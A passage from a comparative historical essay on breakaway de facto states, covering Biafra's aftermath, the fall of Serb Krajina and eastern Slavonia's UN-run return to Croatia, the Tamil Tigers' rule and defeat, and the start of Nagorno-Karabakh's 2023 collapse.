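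The defenders also had good reason to fear a federal victory. In his January memo, Kissinger called Biafran charges of genocide exaggerated but thought there was at least an even chance that an outright victory would lead to some slaughter. No massacre followed the surrender, but aid workers in 1968 could not have known that. Pérouse de Montclos concedes that nobody knows how many people would have died without the flights. A shorter war might have saved hundreds of thousands, but those already starving would have had to survive until it ended.

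Biafra's leaders refused daytime relief flights, which could have carried much more food, because they feared that Nigerian jets would follow the planes in and destroy the airstrip. According to a memo, night relief flights also gave cover to Biafra's arms flights. The federal government objected to specific plans for a land corridor and insisted on inspecting cargoes on its own territory. In early 1969, relief planes could deliver at most 4,000 tons a month, while American officials estimated the need at 30,000 to 40,000.

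French arms probably did more than food to keep the army fighting. In September 1968 Biafran envoys warned that they might soon lose their last airfield. Larger French shipments arrived that autumn, Nigerian commanders noticed the difference, and the front held. But most of the shipments were light weapons and ammunition, and de Gaulle halted major deliveries in October while he waited for a report on how Biafra was using the arms. French military planners thought the irregular supply was the main reason Biafra could not sustain a large attack. Biafra received enough to defend a small area but not to retake its ports.

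Outside help therefore very likely lengthened the war. It is easier to say in hindsight that it could never have changed the result. Biafra's best remaining hope was that Nigeria would fall apart before Biafra ran out of food. In January 1969 tax riots were shaking western Nigeria, and Kissinger judged in his memo that the federal coalition would outlast Biafra's food, "but it's close".

### After the surrender

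Biafra won no concessions on autonomy. Its territory returned to Nigeria under the twelve-state system that Ojukwu had rejected in 1967. Gowon declared that there was "no victor, no vanquished", and his government did not organise reprisals against the Igbo. Many Igbo returned to their careers and regained influence, though complaints of exclusion persisted. The financial terms were much harsher. A federal decree made former Biafrans exchange all their cash for a flat £20 each, which wiped out many people's savings. Traders who had put their money into goods lost less.

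Biafran separatism revived after Nigeria returned to civilian rule in 1999. Its best-known organisation today, the Indigenous People of Biafra, is banned and, unlike Ojukwu's state, governs no territory. A Nigerian court sentenced its leader, Nnamdi Kanu, to life imprisonment for terrorism in November 2025. His appeal had still not been heard a year later, according to allAfrica's *'Don't Convert Kanu's Life Imprisonment to Death Sentence,' Reps Member Tells Govt* (2026), and a south-eastern member of the governing party was calling for a political settlement to free him.

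## Serb Krajina, taken by force in 1995 and its eastern part handed over in 1998

Croatia spent more than three years building an army that could retake Serb Krajina, then took most of it in four days in August 1995, whereas Nigeria needed two and a half years to defeat Biafra. A UN administration handed the last part, eastern Slavonia, to Croatia without a battle in January 1998. Both parts had the same parent state and the same patron, Serbia, so they allow an unusually close comparison of forcible and negotiated reintegration.

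### How Krajina began

Serbs made up about 12% of Croatia's population in 1991. Many lived in a poor, hilly belt along the Bosnian border around the town of Knin, and others in Slavonia, further east. During the Second World War a fascist Croatian regime had murdered several hundred thousand Serbs, and many Serb families feared a repeat when a nationalist party led by Franjo Tuđman won Croatia's first multiparty elections in 1990.

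In its judgment on Milan Martić, a Knin policeman who became Krajina's president, the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY, 2007) described what happened next. In August 1990 Serb leaders called a referendum on autonomy. The Croatian government banned it and sent police to remove weapons from stations in Serb towns, and residents barricaded the roads. The vote went ahead, and 97.7% of voters backed autonomy. In December the Serb leaders proclaimed an autonomous district within Croatia. A day later Croatia adopted a constitution that defined the country as the national state of the Croatian people, which many Serbs saw as a demotion to minority status.

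Croatia declared independence in June 1991, and full-scale war followed. By the end of the year Serb forces held about a third of the country, according to Caspersen's *Intra-ethnic competition and inter-ethnic conflict*. On 19 December the Knin leaders proclaimed the Republika Srpska Krajina. Serb districts in western and eastern Slavonia joined it two months later.

Krajina could not have paid for this itself, because Croatia had stopped funding Serb municipalities in May 1991. Serbia's interior ministry and secret service supplied most of the money and equipment for the Krajina police and helped run a training camp near Knin. From April 1991, a security officer in the Yugoslav army handed out infantry and artillery weapons from the army's depots.

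Judges have differed on how much the Serbian secret service contributed. In a 2021 verdict on two of its senior officials, the court found that they had given the Krajina police weapons, communications equipment, some money and "some limited technical assistance", according to Detektor's *We Know Everything Verdict Outlines Serbia's Role in Croatia, Bosnia Wars* (2021). It also found that a different Serbian police service had helped the Serbs of eastern Slavonia, and that one of that service's officers was the driving force behind their armed units. Serbia therefore had a more direct hold on the east from the beginning.

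Hayball (2015) notes that writers often say Serbia's president, Slobodan Milošević, orchestrated the whole rebellion, although nobody had studied Serbia's role closely. The local leaders sometimes went further than he wanted. In April 1991 they declared Krajina part of Serbia and planned a referendum on annexation. Milošević publicly objected, and they changed the ballot to also cover remaining in Yugoslavia.

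### UN troops between the armies

In November 1991 Tuđman, Milošević and the Yugoslav defence minister signed a plan drawn up by the American envoy Cyrus Vance. The Yugoslav army would leave Croatia, the Serb militias would disarm, and about 14,000 UN troops would protect everyone living in the Serb-held areas. Refugees would eventually go home.

UN troops began arriving in April 1992, but Krajina never fully disarmed. The plan allowed local police to carry weapons, so the authorities created new police brigades under a Yugoslav army general and repainted military vehicles blue. Heavier weapons went into depots with two locks, one for the UN and one for Krajina. When Croatian troops attacked around the Maslenica bridge in January 1993, the Krajina forces took weapons back out of the depots.

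Few of the Croats whom Serb forces had driven out could return. The ICTY later convicted Martić for his part in a joint criminal enterprise, a plan he shared with Milošević and others to create a unified Serbian state through a campaign of crimes against non-Serbs.

The ceasefire helped both sides at first. Caspersen argues that the UN presence gave the Krajina leaders a false sense of security and made them less willing to negotiate, which fits Kolstø's description of peacekeepers as extra border guards. Tuđman, who had lost territory and popularity, needed the fighting to stop so he could strengthen his army. The UN troops did not prevent Croatia from taking small areas in 1992 and 1993, and each attack tested how foreign governments would react.

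### Croatia's army grows

In September 1991 the UN Security Council banned arms sales to all of Yugoslavia. The embargo initially favoured the Serbs because the Yugoslav army already had large stocks. Croatia captured tanks and artillery by besieging Yugoslav army barracks that autumn, then smuggled in more weapons, many of them from former communist countries. From 1994 Iran sent weapons through Croatia to the Bosnian government, and Croatia kept a share. The United States knew about the shipments and chose not to stop them. A firm of retired American officers won a contract to train the Croatian army, though its contribution to the later victories is disputed.

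A second change came in Bosnia, where in March 1994 the United States brokered an end to the war between Bosnian Croats and the mainly Muslim Bosnian government. Croatian troops could then operate in western Bosnia, behind Knin. By the end of July 1995 they had taken the town of Grahovo and cut the main road from Knin to Bosnian Serb territory.

### A patron with other priorities

Serbia's support for Krajina had always been conditional. Milan Babić, Krajina's first president, opposed the Vance Plan because he expected the UN troops to leave and wanted the Yugoslav army to stay. Milošević denounced him in an open letter. In February 1992 members of Krajina's parliament met away from Babić's stronghold in Knin, removed him and accepted the plan. Goran Hadžić, an ally of Milošević from eastern Slavonia, replaced him.

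Hadžić never controlled Knin, where Martić's police were the strongest force, and eventually he could go there only under heavy escort. In February 1993, Serb politicians from western Slavonia agreed with Croatian officials on terms for the return of refugees. The Krajina authorities dismissed the politicians and later arrested them for treason.

The presidential election that followed shows how closely the Serbian government could manage Krajina's politics. Babić apparently won the first round outright, but the electoral commission, under strong Serbian influence, annulled results in several of his strongholds and put him at 49.89%, just short of victory. Martić won the second round in January 1994 with money and media support from Serbia, and then fell out with Milošević as well. In *Belgrade, Pale, Knin*, Caspersen (2007) concludes that Milošević could not always control the Serb leaders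 in Croatia and Bosnia. He could choose between rivals in Knin, but each new ally built up armed supporters and political connections of his own.

Meanwhile Milošević's priorities were changing. UN sanctions imposed in 1992 had badly damaged the economy of Yugoslavia, by then reduced to Serbia and Montenegro, and he wanted them lifted. In January 1994 his government signed a joint statement with Croatia on normalising relations. That summer he closed the border to most trade with the Bosnian Serbs because they had rejected an international peace plan. The closure also hurt Krajina, whose supplies from Serbia crossed Bosnian Serb territory.

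Serbia kept up some of its support for Krajina. Yugoslavia continued to pay many officers in Krajina's army, and a Yugoslav general took command of it in May 1995. This help kept the army going, but it was not a promise to fight for Krajina if Croatia attacked.

### The Z-4 plan

In January 1995 diplomats from the United States, Russia, the European Union and the UN offered Krajina an alternative to war. Their Z-4 plan would have given the areas around Knin their own parliament, police, currency and taxes, and links with Serbia. Eastern and western Slavonia would have had less autonomy, and Croatia would have regained full sovereignty over five years. Caspersen describes the proposed arrangement as close to a state within a state.

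Martić refused even to look at the plan. Tuđman had just announced that Croatia would not renew the UN troops' mandate, and Martić said he would not negotiate while they were due to leave. This was a commitment problem, since the autonomy on offer would have been hard to defend once the peacekeepers had gone and Croatia was stronger. But when the UN agreed in March to keep a smaller force there, Martić still refused, saying that its new mandate no longer included protecting Krajina.

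Martić later said that Milošević had ordered him to reject the plan, and the ICTY heard testimony that said the same. But Borislav Mikelić, Krajina's prime minister and Milošević's closest ally there, openly supported the plan, which is hard to reconcile with such an order. Milošević may have been content with a refusal that made Krajina easier to abandon. Caspersen adds that both Martić and Babić feared hardliners in their own police and army. Croatia's leaders also had hardliners on their side, and they never had to decide whether to accept the plan.

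On 2 August 1995, Babić, by then prime minister, accepted the plan as a basis for talks. Croatia demanded that Krajina accept Croatian rule immediately, and attacked on 4 August.

### Operations Flash and Storm

Croatia had already retaken western Slavonia in May, in Operation Flash. Krajina forces responded by firing rockets with cluster warheads at Zagreb, the Croatian capital, killing seven people and injuring about 200. Serbia's only official reaction to the loss of western Slavonia was a protest from the Yugoslav foreign ministry.

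Operation Storm was far larger. The figures below are approximate, especially for Serb losses.

| | Flash, May 1995 | Storm, August 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Croatian forces | 7,000 | 130,000–150,000 |
| Krajina forces | 4,000 | 30,000–40,000 |
| Main fighting | 2 days | 4 days |
| Croatian soldiers killed | 40–60 | 200 |
| Serbs killed | 190–280, including civilians | 560 soldiers and 200–1,200 civilians |
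| Serbs who fled | 12,000–15,000 | 150,000–200,000 |

Estimates of civilian deaths in Operation Storm come from groups with different methods and loyalties. Croatian prosecutors counted 214, and the Croatian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group, counted 677. Veritas, a Serb documentation centre, puts the number at about 1,200, including missing people. Many of the victims were elderly villagers who had stayed behind, and some died weeks after the fighting ended.

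Croatian troops attacked along a front of more than 600 kilometres and entered Knin on the second day. The Krajina army had few reserves and no safe supply route. On the first evening Martić ordered the evacuation of civilians from the Knin area, and many soldiers left with their families. Neither the Bosnian Serbs nor Serbia sent help. When Knin fell, Milošević reportedly said, "Imagine, those fools withdrew", and the Serbian media were told to blame the local leaders.

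Krajina's infighting, which Caspersen calls its downfall, certainly helped to delay a compromise until Croatia no longer needed one. But even a united leadership would have faced an army about four times the size of its own, with Croatian forces on both sides of Knin.

Foreign governments did little to stop the operation. Kolstø calls Western criticism remarkably muted and warns that such a mild response might encourage other parent states to use force. The timing probably helped Croatia. Bosnian Serb forces had killed about 8,000 men and boys at Srebrenica three weeks earlier, and Krajina troops were attacking Bihać, another enclave held by the Bosnian government, until Storm broke the siege.

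### Recovery of territory or planned expulsion?

Croatia's government regards Storm as the lawful liberation of its own land. Most states had recognised Croatia within borders that included Krajina, and years of talks had failed to restore Croatian control there. A defence lawyer in the later trial of Croatian generals argued that Krajina was an "illegal entity" within Croatia and the operation therefore "completely legal", according to IWPR's *Martic Judgment May Help Operation Storm Defence*. Many Serbs regard Storm as the planned expulsion of a whole community. A state can be entitled to retake territory and still commit crimes in doing so, and the tribunal ruled only on the conduct of the operation.

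The Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutors charged three men. Ante Gotovina had commanded the Split military district, Mladen Markač the interior ministry's special police, and Ivan Čermak the Knin garrison, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *Gotovina et al. (IT-06-90) “Operation Storm”*. In April 2011 the trial judges acquitted Čermak but unanimously convicted the other two, sentencing Gotovina to 24 years and Markač to 18. SENSE's *Gotovina and Markac Final Judgment Slated for 16 November 2012* (2012) reports that the judges found both men had joined a criminal enterprise, headed by Tuđman, to remove Krajina's Serbs by force.

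The judges relied heavily on the transcript of a meeting on the island of Brioni on 31 July 1995 and on the pattern of shelling in Knin and three other towns. At the meeting, Tuđman and his commanders discussed striking the Serbs so hard that they would in effect disappear, and leaving civilians a way out. The judges assumed that a shell had been aimed at a military target if it landed within 200 metres of one. About 95% of the shells landed that close. The judges treated the rest as evidence of unlawful attacks on the towns and concluded that the shelling had driven civilians out. They gave little weight to Martić's evacuation order.

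On appeal, all five judges agreed that the trial judges had no evidence for the 200-metre limit. According to the International Law Observer, a legal blog, three of them held that without the limit the artillery attacks could no longer be called unlawful, and that the finding of a criminal enterprise therefore failed too. On that view, the Brioni discussion could have been about a legitimate attack. The court acquitted both generals in November 2012 and released them. SENSE, a news agency that covered the tribunal, points out that the two panels had relied on the same facts and law. Fausto Pocar, one of the two dissenting judges, wrote that the judgment contradicted "any sense of justice".

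Croatian soldiers and civilians killed Serbs and burned thousands of their houses after the battle, and Croatian courts convicted few of those responsible. The acquittals did not rule out these crimes or settle what Tuđman had wanted. In 2015 the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, rejected Serbia's claim that Storm was genocide. But it concluded from the Brioni transcript that Croatia's leaders expected most Serbs to flee, were satisfied with that prospect and wanted to encourage it.

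Croatia had a strong claim to the territory, and the evidence probably best supports the view that its leaders wanted the land without most of the Serbs who lived there. Their policy after the battle supports this. Within weeks the government took control of abandoned Serb homes and began housing Croat refugees in them, which left many Serbs with nowhere to return to.

### Why eastern Slavonia ended differently

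After Operation Storm, Krajina's leaders held only eastern Slavonia, a strip of farmland and oil wells on the Danube. In 1991 the Yugoslav army and Serb militias had destroyed its main town, Vukovar, in a three-month siege and expelled most of the region's Croats. Croatia had as much reason to retake the region as it had to retake Knin, but an attack there was riskier because the region bordered Serbia and the Yugoslav army could intervene quickly. The army had moved tanks towards the border during Storm.

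The local leaders were also easier for Milošević to control. Hadžić had returned to politics there, Serbian paramilitaries were strong, and by July 1995 only one municipality in the region still supported Knin. One of the region's leaders told Caspersen that after Knin fell, they concluded they would share its fate unless they made a deal. They could see that Croatia could attack and that Serbia might not defend them.

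Milošević and Tuđman settled the future of eastern Slavonia in November 1995 at the Bosnian peace talks in Dayton, Ohio. Croatia had refused to accept a Bosnian settlement without an arrangement for the region, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *United Nations Transitional Administration for Eastern Slavonia, Baranja and Western Sirmium (UNTAES)*. Milošević wanted the settlement to get relief from sanctions. He insisted that a local Serb sign the agreement to make his own role less visible. Croatian and local Serb representatives signed the Erdut Agreement on 12 November. It asked the UN to govern the region for 12 months, with an extension of up to a year if either side requested one, according to the United Nations' *Brief Chronology*.

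The UN administration, UNTAES, had much more power than the force sent to Krajina in 1992. Jacques Klein, an American, ran both its civilian and military sides and could overrule local officials. UNTAES had about 5,000 troops for 2,600 square kilometres, more than twice as many per square kilometre as the earlier force, and could call on NATO aircraft. In May 1996 it took over an oil field from a Serb paramilitary unit. Serb forces disarmed or left within a month. The UN then set up a mixed police force and organised local elections.

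These differences reinforced one another, so one case cannot show which mattered most. The UN force could disarm the Serbs because Milošević had agreed to it, and the fall of Knin had left local leaders little choice but to cooperate. Eastern Slavonia's peaceful return therefore depended partly on the earlier use of force, and it is weak evidence that a strong UN mission in 1994 could have saved Krajina from war. In Florea's data, Krajina is a single de facto state that ended by force, although its eastern part was returned by agreement.

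The agreement promised residents equal rights, the return of their property and the right to stay. But the Serbs gave up their weapons before they knew whether Croatia would keep those promises. Peace Accords Matrix's *UN Transitional Authority* records that in 1996 their representatives asked for UNTAES to stay another year, while Tuđman offered three months. It stayed for the full two years allowed and left on 15 January 1998. In the mission's last weeks, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan called it a "positive precedent" for the former Yugoslavia, according to the Croatian news agency Hina (1998).

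About 130,000 people lived in the region when the UN arrived, mostly Serbs, many of them refugees from other parts of Croatia. Over the next few years tens of thousands left for Serbia or further abroad because they were afraid, had no work, or were living in houses whose Croat owners were returning, but a large Serb community remained. Serbs made up about a third of Vukovar's population in both the 1991 and 2001 censuses, while in Knin their share fell from about 80% to about 20%. A party founded by Serb leaders in eastern Slavonia in 1997 later supported several Croatian governments in parliament.

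## Tamil Eelam's military defeat, 1984–2009

The Tamil Tigers fought for a separate state in northern and eastern Sri Lanka called Tamil Eelam, which no government ever recognised. They lost their patron in the late 1980s but held territory for another two decades, whereas Serb Krajina fell within days once Serbia had stopped protecting it. The Sri Lankan army took all of the Tigers' territory between July 2006 and May 2009.

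### How the war began

Most Sri Lankans are Sinhalese, and most Sinhalese are Buddhists. Tamils, who are mostly Hindu, form the majority in the north and live alongside Muslims and Sinhalese in the east. In 1956 the government made Sinhala the only official language, which shut many Tamils out of public jobs. Later governments settled Sinhalese farmers in Tamil areas and made it harder for Tamil students to enter university. The main Tamil parties first asked for a federation and, when that failed, for a separate state.

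More than 30 militant groups formed, including the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam (the Tigers), which Velupillai Prabhakaran founded in 1976. In July 1983 the Tigers killed 13 soldiers in an ambush. Sinhalese mobs then killed hundreds of Tamils, perhaps as many as 3,000, in riots that turned a small insurgency into a war. *Governance Practices and Symbolism* (Terpstra and Frerks, 2018) notes evidence that the government was complicit in the riots.

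### India as patron, then as enemy

India trained and armed several Tamil groups from 1983, partly because of sympathy for them in its state of Tamil Nadu. Florea measures outside military aid by counting how many of five types a de facto state received, and gives Tamil Eelam a four for 1984–1988 and a one after that. A four seems too high for 1988, when Indian troops were fighting the Tigers.

In June 1987 the Sri Lankan army was advancing on Jaffna, the main Tamil city, when Indian aircraft dropped food to its residents. The Sri Lankan government took this as a warning and halted the offensive. The next month India and Sri Lanka agreed that Tamil areas would get provincial autonomy, the militants would disarm and Indian peacekeepers would supervise. India met Walter's conditions for a credible guarantor, but the Tigers had not signed the agreement and did not want provincial autonomy. They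 gave up only some of their weapons and were at war with the Indians by October.

India eventually sent about 80,000 soldiers and lost about 1,200. It drove the Tigers out of Jaffna but could not destroy them in the jungle. Sri Lanka's new president, Ranasinghe Premadasa, wanted the Indians to leave and secretly gave the Tigers weapons to use against them. The last Indian troops left in March 1990.

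A Tiger suicide bomber killed Rajiv Gandhi, the former prime minister who had sent the troops, during India's 1991 election campaign. India banned the Tigers and never helped them again. Another suicide bomber killed Premadasa in 1993.

Florea counts Tamil Eelam as a de facto state from 1984, and by that count it lasted 25 years. Indian troops held its towns for more than two of those years. It lasted 19 years if counted from the Indian withdrawal, when the Tigers began to build a government.

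### A government partly paid for by its enemy

The Tigers took over the Jaffna peninsula in 1990 and expelled all the Muslims in the north. When the army captured Jaffna in 1995, the Tigers retreated with much of the peninsula's population to the Vanni, a poor, forested region further south. Kilinochchi, a small town in the Vanni, later became their capital.

Terpstra and Frerks based their account of Tiger rule on more than 150 interviews. The Tigers had a police force with traffic, crime prevention and environmental sections. Their judges sat in six district courts, two high courts, an appeals court and a top court, and they trained lawyers at their own college. Several interviewees remembered police who took no bribes. Others, especially in the east, said that judges forced people to accept their verdicts. Every family in the Vanni had to give the Tigers at least one fighter, and recruiters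 took children by force. Some interviews took place while government intelligence officers were still watching the area, so people may have held back both praise and criticism.

At Omanthai, on the main road into the Vanni, uniformed customs officers inspected vehicles and charged import taxes. *Performing an Insurgent Sovereign Experiment*, by Klem, describes the post as an attempt to run a border better than the Sri Lankan state did. Klem also recounts a meeting in 2000 with a Tiger commander in the eastern town of Sampur. The commander casually mentioned where Klem's young Tamil interpreter lived, the names of his parents and sister, and things in their living room, and the interpreter came out with shaking hands.

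The Tigers left schools and hospitals largely to the Sri Lankan government, which paid the doctors, teachers and local officials. These staff worked under Tiger instructions, and government offices could fly only the Tiger flag. Tiger leaders had asked for this arrangement in 1990. It gave them services they could not easily have afforded themselves, and it let Colombo show that it was still the government of the whole island. Klem and Maunaguru found in *Public authority under sovereign encroachment* that the Tigers also took control of the village development societies and the aid money that passed through them.

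Scholars disagree about how much of a state this was. Stokke's *State Formation and Political Change in LTTE-controlled Areas in Sri Lanka* (2006) describes an emerging state that put security before welfare and ruled by largely authoritarian means. Sarvananthan's *In Pursuit of a Mythical State of Tamil Eelam* (2007), a reply to a longer article by Stokke, uses statistics to dispute that article's claims about what the Tigers had built. Colombo paid for the schools and hospitals, so they are poor evidence of Tiger state-building. The courts, police and taxes are better evidence, and they are enough to meet Florea's criteria.

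The Sri Lankan government's payments probably helped Tamil Eelam survive without a patron. They also left it vulnerable, because the government decided what medicine and other supplies could enter. The government tightened its embargo after 2006, and surgeons ran out of bandages and sedatives in the last months of the war.

### Money, ships and terrorist listings

The Tigers replaced Indian aid with their own supply network. Tamils who had fled to Canada, Britain and elsewhere sent money, some willingly and some under threat. Common estimates put the Tigers' income at $200–300 million a year. Their agents bought weapons on the black market and moved them in a small fleet of ocean-going freighters. The Tigers' navy, the Sea Tigers, met the freighters offshore and brought the cargo in, using fast attack boats and boats packed with explosives to hold off Sri Lankan patrols. Unlike Biafra, which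 lost its coast within a year, the Tigers kept theirs until 2009.

The Tamil Tigers also took weapons from the army. In 1996 they overran the base at Mullaitivu and killed more than 1,000 soldiers. In April 2000 they captured Elephant Pass, the strip of land that connects Jaffna to the rest of the island, but failed to retake Jaffna.

Foreign governments gradually made this network illegal. The United States banned the Tigers in 1997, and Britain followed in early 2001. After the attacks of September 2001, governments became much less tolerant of armed separatists. Australia and Canada barred Tiger fundraising in 2002, and Canada and the European Union listed the Tigers as terrorists in 2006. Police in several countries then arrested fundraisers and arms buyers, including men who had tried to buy anti-aircraft missiles in New York. The listings alone had a limited effect, since the Tigers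 won at Elephant Pass three years after the American ban.

### The ceasefire

By the end of 2001 both sides had reasons to stop fighting. The Tigers had attacked the country's main airport that July and destroyed or damaged much of the national airline's fleet, and the economy was shrinking. In February 2002 a new prime minister, Ranil Wickremesinghe, signed a Norwegian-brokered ceasefire that acknowledged the Tigers' control of territory. Diplomats and aid workers came to Kilinochchi, and Tiger delegations toured European capitals.

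In December 2002 the two sides agreed to explore a federal structure within a united Sri Lanka. Each then faced a backlash from its own supporters. Wickremesinghe had only a slim majority in parliament, and the president, Chandrika Kumaratunga, was hostile to him, so he could not promise to change the constitution. The Tigers therefore had little reason to believe that he or his successors could deliver autonomy. The government also had little reason to trust the Tigers, who kept recruiting children and killing opponents during the truce.

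The Tigers suspended talks in April 2003, complaining, among other things, that the American ban kept them from attending a donor meeting in Washington. Klem, who used the Norwegian foreign ministry's confidential archives, argues that Norway treated the two sides as equals when the rest of the world did not. Norwegian diplomats had privately assured Colombo that a separate Tamil state was "out of the question". As in Croatia, the parent state was better able to use the truce than the separatists were. The government could buy arms and recruit soldiers, while the Tigers drew criticism for smuggling and conscription.

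That autumn the Tigers proposed to run the north and east for five years, with powers close to independence. Kumaratunga responded by declaring a state of emergency and taking over three ministries.

The Tigers enforced a boycott of the November 2005 presidential election in areas they controlled or where they could intimidate voters. Mahinda Rajapaksa, who had campaigned against concessions, beat Wickremesinghe by about 180,000 votes. Most Tamils would probably have preferred Wickremesinghe, so the boycott may have decided the result.

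### The Karuna split

In March 2004 the Tigers' eastern commander, known as Karuna, broke away with several thousand fighters. He said he disagreed with Prabhakaran about strategy, and complained that northerners held nearly all the senior posts while easterners made up much of the dead. Prabhakaran's supporters said Karuna was escaping an inquiry into missing money.

The northern Tigers attacked Karuna in April 2004 and defeated him within days. He sent most of his fighters home and went over to the government, and the men who stayed with him helped the army find and kill Tigers in the east. The Tigers had lost many of their eastern recruits and could no longer rely on the region. The Indian Ocean tsunami that December killed thousands more people along their coast. The disaster helped bring peace to Aceh, but not to Sri Lanka.

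### The campaign of 2006–2009

In July 2006 the Tigers closed a sluice gate that supplied water to farmers in the east, and the army attacked to reopen it. The closure was more a trigger for war than its cause, since both sides had been killing each other's people for months.

The Tigers then claimed about 15,000 square kilometres, nearly a quarter of the island, but they governed less than that. A map in Richards's *An Institutional History of the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam (LTTE)* marks the areas they held before 2007 as only partly under their control.

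| Date | The army's latest gain | Left to the Tigers |
|---|---|---|
| July 2006 | None yet | About 15,000 sq km, much of it contested |
| July 2007 | The last Tiger strongholds in the east | The Vanni |
| 2 January 2009 | Kilinochchi | The north-eastern Vanni |
| Early February 2009 | Mullaitivu, the last sizeable town | Under 200 sq km |
| 8 May 2009 | Most of the remaining coast | Under 5 sq km |
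| 18 May 2009 | The last beach, where Prabhakaran died | Nothing |

The army grew from about 120,000 soldiers in 2005 to more than 200,000 in 2009. The Tigers probably had 10,000 to 20,000 fighters at the start of this period, many of them conscripts. In earlier offensives the army had advanced up one main road, leaving long flanks that the Tigers could attack. This time it advanced on several fronts at once and sent small teams behind the lines to kill commanders. It took the west coast of the Vanni first, which cut the short smuggling route from India.

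China and Pakistan supplied Sri Lanka with ammunition and heavy weapons, Israel supplied aircraft and patrol boats, and Ukraine supplied fighter jets. India provided radar, intelligence and help at sea. Indian officials had disliked how much respect Norway's approach gave the Tigers, and Rajiv Gandhi's party had returned to power in 2004. The United States helped locate Tiger ships, though it later cut military aid over human rights.

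Between September 2006 and October 2007 the Sri Lankan navy sank eight of the Tigers' supply ships, some of them more than 1,000 kilometres from Sri Lanka. The Tigers could not quickly replace them because the new terrorist listings had made it harder to move money and buy vessels. When the army entered the Vanni in force, the Tigers were relying largely on existing stocks.

By the government's count, more than 6,200 soldiers died between 2006 and 2009. The army said it had killed 22,000 Tigers, a figure nobody has checked.

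### How many civilians died

More than 300,000 civilians moved east with the retreating Tigers. From January 2009 the government declared a series of ever smaller "no-fire zones" for them. Tiger fighters placed guns among the civilians, shot people who tried to leave and kept conscripting teenagers. The army shelled the zones, including the makeshift hospitals inside them. In February the government said only about 70,000 civilians were trapped, and it sent food for far fewer people than were there. It later held some 280,000 survivors in closed camps.

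In June 2010 the UN secretary-general, Ban Ki-moon, appointed three experts to advise him on what should follow. Hensman's *The UN Report on Accountability in Sri Lanka* (2011) explains that the panel collected existing information and judged which allegations were credible, rather than carrying out its own investigation. The panel concluded that government shelling had caused most of the civilian deaths in the final phase of the war.

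The panel started from a tally by UN staff in Sri Lanka, who had cross-checked reports from observers inside the war zone. It thought the tally was much too low because the observers could not see every death, survivors often left bodies where they lay, and the staff had stopped counting five days before the war ended. Doctors had also reported about 40,000 operations, which suggested far more wounded, and so probably more dead, than the tally showed. The panel wrote that there was still no reliable figure, but that it could not rule out as many as 40,000 civilian deaths. People often quote that number as the panel's estimate, though it was the top of a range.

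| Source | Number | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| UN staff in Sri Lanka, 2009 | 7,721 killed | Observers' reports, August 2008 to 13 May 2009 |
| Sri Lankan government, 2012 | About 9,000 killed, including Tigers | A survey of households in the north |
| UN panel, 2011 | Up to 40,000 killed | The staff tally, medical records and other sources |
| UN internal review, 2012 | More than 70,000 unaccounted for | Information the review considered credible |
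| Bishop of Mannar, 2011 | 146,679 unaccounted for | Population before the final months minus people who came out |

The bishop subtracted the 282,380 people who had reached government territory from the 429,059 whom local officials had recorded in October 2008. The result, 146,679, depends on the October figure, which officials in Tiger territory had reason to inflate to obtain more food. It also includes people who slipped out without registering. The government's survey could miss deaths, because when a whole family died, nobody was left to report them. A toll well above 10,000 seems very likely, but the evidence does not allow a much more precise estimate.

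During the fighting the government said it was rescuing hostages under a policy of "zero civilian casualties". After Sri Lankan media published a leaked version of the UN panel's report in April 2011, nearly all the Sinhalese parties condemned it and millions signed a petition against it, according to *UN Panel Report on Accountability in Sri Lanka*, a comment from the Indian defence institute IDSA. In December a government-appointed commission accepted that civilians had died but attributed the deaths to crossfire. Human Rights Watch (2012) objected that the commission had largely ignored the panel's detailed findings on government abuses.

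### Why it lasted so long and fell so fast

The lack of a patron cannot by itself explain the timing of the Tigers' defeat. They had no patron when they won at Mullaitivu and Elephant Pass, and had managed without one for most of their existence. But the lack of a patron does help explain why nobody stopped the army in 2009. India had halted the army's advance on Jaffna in 1987 with a single airdrop, but in 2009, when far more civilians were dying, it backed the Sri Lankan government. Nine days after the war ended, the UN Human Rights Council voted 29 to 12 for a resolution that largely welcomed the victory.

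The loss of the supply ships and the Karuna split both fit the timing much better. In the 1990s, the Tigers had moved back into the east when the army concentrated on the north. After 2007, the army could hold the east with Karuna's help and send most of its troops to the Vanni. But the split can explain only part of the defeat, because the northern Tigers defeated Karuna easily and still had most of their heavy weapons in 2006. Krajina's leaders were also divided, and political scientists have tested fragmentation as a predictor across many de facto states.

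Rajapaksa's supporters attribute the victory to political will, meaning a government that would accept any losses and ignore any foreign protest. Earlier governments had also accepted heavy losses, but that had not been enough against a well-supplied enemy. From May 1997 the army fought for some 18 months to open the highway through the Vanni, suffering thousands of casualties, and in November 1999 the Tigers took back nearly all the ground within days.

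The government's readiness to inflict civilian deaths mattered more after Kilinochchi fell. The Tigers had by then almost certainly lost the war, and foreign governments were pressing for a pause to let civilians out. Another Sri Lankan government might have accepted a truce that left some Tigers alive and armed. Rajapaksa's pressed on even as civilians died in large numbers in the no-fire zones. The split in the Tigers and the loss of their ships therefore probably explain most of the army's success up to January 2009, and the government's readiness to inflict civilian deaths is much of the reason its victory was so complete.

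The Tigers' choices made their defeat more complete. When the much larger Indian army took Jaffna in 1987, the Tigers scattered into the jungle and survived. By 2009 they had a capital, a border post and a claim to statehood to defend, and they fought mostly as a regular army behind earth walls and trenches. Prabhakaran kept his remaining commanders and fighters together on a shrinking strip of coast, apparently hoping that the deaths of trapped civilians would force other governments to intervene.

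## Nagorno-Karabakh's collapse in 2023

Unlike the Tamil Tigers in their last years, Nagorno-Karabakh had a neighbouring state that armed and funded it, and from 2020 it also had Russian peacekeepers. Azerbaijan, its parent state, still forced it to surrender within 24 hours in September 2023, and almost the entire Armenian population of just over 100,000 left within about a week. It fell so quickly because Azerbaijan had already won a much larger war in 2020 and had blockaded the remaining territory for nine months.

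### How Armenian forces won the first war

In 1923 the Soviet government made Nagorno-Karabakh an autonomous province of Soviet Azerbaijan. It drew the boundary to exclude several Azerbaijani villages, which ensured a large Armenian majority. The province was only a few kilometres from Soviet Armenia at the closest point. Landgraf and Seferian (2024) explain in *A "Frozen Conflict" Boils Over* that the arrangement mattered little in daily life while both republics belonged to one country.

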